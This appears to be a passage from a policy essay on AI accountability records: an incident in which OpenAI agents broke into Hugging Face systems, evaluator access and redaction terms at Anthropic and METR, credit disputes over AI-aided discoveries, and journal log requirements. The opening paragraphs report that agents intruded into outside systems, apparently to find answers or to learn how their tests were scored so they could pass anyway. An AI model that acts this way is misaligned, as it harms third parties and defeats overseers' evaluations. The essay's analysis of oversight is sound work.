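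On 5 July, after the package store crashed, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The company had records of the behaviour for weeks, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand what the messages meant.

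The two reports differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were trying to solve their tests and inferred that Hugging Face might have solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The motive affects the remedy, because protecting the answers better would do little to stop agents that want to fool the scoring. The public can't determine which account is right because the raw transcripts remain private.

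The two reports also confirm each other less fully than it might seem. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, checking its claims was outside their scope, and both accounts draw on records that OpenAI held. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but it chose them itself. Hugging Face's records are more independent. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts match that date.

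### From one inquiry to regular access

An inquiry of this kind starts after the damage is done and happens only if investigators are invited. METR has published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk of losing control of AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team, a step towards more regular access. The company argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

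In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) writes that six METR researchers receive company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Under the reported terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may comment publicly on the redactions, including whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

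Anthropic had more freedom to redact an assessment that appeared three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the support is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. This requires a lot of trust, because METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

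Cotra, one of the investigators in the OpenAI inquiry, had warned about this kind of trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to speak of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can certify a firm's books in private because accounting rules are public and fairly stable. If the rules for AI safety don't exist yet, other researchers need to see the evidence to develop them.

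*Total research transparency would be nice* reports that, under current norms, evaluators have to justify in advance why each piece of information they want to publish matters. Fixed categories for redactions put more of that burden on the company, which has to show that a redaction fits one of them. Companies might respond by letting fewer people in, which is a real risk while access remains voluntary. Even so, Anthropic's October terms look better than a general right to redact, because the company can still redact for its strongest reasons but can't remove material just because it is awkward.

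Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake could find it hard to publish a report that damages its partner. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports on a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that sets conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

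Legislation will require some of the outside review that developers now invite voluntarily. MINT Research reports that from January 2028, Illinois will require developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits. These developers will still choose their own auditors, but they must publish summaries of the audits.

The hypothetical hospital could write similar terms into its trial protocol before the first patient is screened. The statistician would see every coded transcript on the hospital's computers and could publish her counts and conclusions without permission. Within two weeks, the hospital could remove only information that might identify a patient, and each removal would leave a visible mark. The vendor would have to accept these terms too, because the transcripts contain its model's output.

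### Two disputes over credit

Records of AI use can also be evidence about where an idea came from. In September 2026, two AI companies announced discoveries that resembled unpublished work by people who had used their tools.

About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and produced a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can yield infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had sent to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

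Anthropic announced the discovery of an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. About 950 Claude agents had found it by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), in The New York Times, reports Anthropic's position that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot access them.

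An idea could have travelled by several routes, and each would leave traces in a different record.

| Question | Record that could answer it | Who holds it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did staff read the researchers' conversations? | Access log and staff permissions for stored conversations | The AI company | Whether someone heard about the work in person |
| Did the conversations enter the training data? | Dated list of training data, and the training dates of the model used | The AI company | Whether the same idea came from another source |
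| Did people steer the agents towards the result? | Every instruction to the agents, including abandoned attempts | The AI company | Where those people got the idea |
| What had the researchers revealed, and when? | Their prompts and uploaded files, with times | The researchers and the AI company | Whether anyone used it |
| When did each side have the result? | Dated drafts and code | Each side | Whether the later side worked independently |

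Checking OpenAI's two denials in the Navier–Stokes case would require different records. Training dates could quickly settle the denial about prompts. If OpenAI finished training the model before Buckmaster sent the first relevant prompt, the prompts can't have shaped the model through training. If training continued after that, someone would have to search the training data.

Buckmaster's complaint, however, is that OpenAI *heard* of the work, and an access log doesn't record a conversation between two people. The most useful evidence would be the company's first written plan and the instructions it gave the agents. If these didn't include the method, an investigator could search the agents' transcripts for where it first appeared and read how they had reached it. If the first instructions included the method, OpenAI would have to explain who proposed it and when. Even a date after the alleged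 leak would not prove copying, since several experts may turn to the same promising method at the same time.

Anthropic's two statements, if true, rule out training on the conversations and direct access by the biology team, but they do not address the explanation that Mestre considers more likely. To check that explanation, an outsider would need to see the instructions given to the 950 agents, a list of the databases they could search, and a record of any point at which a person narrowed the search or chose among the candidates. Both teams might also have found the same enzymes independently. Only Anthropic's records could show how its agents found them, although the Copenhagen team's dated files could show what that team knew and when.

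The companies hold most of the decisive evidence, and neither would want to give its training data to a rival or a critic. A neutral examiner could work on site, as the METR team did at OpenAI. The researchers would give the examiner distinctive phrases, formulas or DNA sequences from their prompts, and the examiner would search the training data and report only the matches. This search would find copied text but could miss a summary or paraphrase. The examiner would also need records of who could read the conversations on the relevant dates, because current settings show only who can read them now.

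Researchers can protect themselves before a dispute by exporting their conversations and depositing a dated fingerprint of their drafts. If a dispute begins, they should immediately ask the company to suspend deletion. But these steps would not show what happened on the company's side.

### Should journals demand the logs?

Disputes like these would be easier to resolve if a third party had received the record at publication. Luo and colleagues found that logs and code made faults in AI-run research much easier to detect, and recommended that journals and conferences require both with the paper. There are four serious objections to this requirement.

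A run of a million tokens contains around 750,000 words, which would take a reviewer about 50 hours to read. If a paper rests on 15 such runs, no volunteer reviewer will read them all. An index linking each claim to its log entries would let reviewers check only the three or four entries that matter. At the price assumed earlier, an automated reader could also search all 15 runs for about $30, though someone would still have to confirm each passage it flagged.

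Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing logs than to submitting them for review. The hypothetical hospital could not attach its patients' notes to a paper, but it could place the coded transcripts in a controlled repository, where an editor or an approved reviewer could open them. Medical researchers already share sensitive patient data this way. Access would be slower, and some reviewers would decline the extra paperwork.

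Companies will object that logs reveal prompts, tools and methods that competitors would like to copy. A neutral reader could examine the logs in confidence, but METR's November assessment shows how little the public may then learn. A better answer is to require only the evidence each claim needs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof can be trusted without a log, because a computer has checked it. That check can't establish whether agents found the proof in 88 hours or how much of the idea came from people. A journal could publish the proof and leave out the account of its discovery unless the company opened the record.

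Selective submission is the hardest problem. Suppose a method has no real effect, but each run of an AI research system has a 10% chance of producing an impressive result by luck. A team that runs the system 15 times has a 79% chance of getting at least one such result. It could then submit only the log of that run, which would mislead reviewers even though it was genuine and complete.

Journals could require a list of all runs and check it against the vendor's usage statement. A statement showing fifteen days of heavy use would not match a list that covers one day. A team could also register its plan with the journal before the first run, so that missing runs would be easier to notice. These measures would catch careless authors and some dishonest ones, but not a team that used a second account or ran an open-weight model on its own machines. A company that publishes research done with its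 own model would supply its own usage statement, so the check would not be independent.

The objections are strong reasons not to make reviewers read every full log, but much weaker reasons not to make authors keep one. A workable rule would require authors to submit the exact instructions, the list of runs, the entries behind the main claims and a fingerprint of the complete log. The complete log would stay in a repository that the editor could open if questions arose. The journal could also audit a random 5% of accepted papers. An author who concealed runs in one paper would probably avoid an audit, but one who did so in ten papers would have a 40% chance of being audited at least once.

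The rule should apply to papers for which an AI system chose, ran or analysed the experiments, and not to papers whose authors only used a model to correct their English. Journals would also have to budget for maintaining the repository and paying the auditors. A small laboratory may find even the list of runs burdensome if its software does not produce one automatically, so journals should announce the requirement well before they enforce it.
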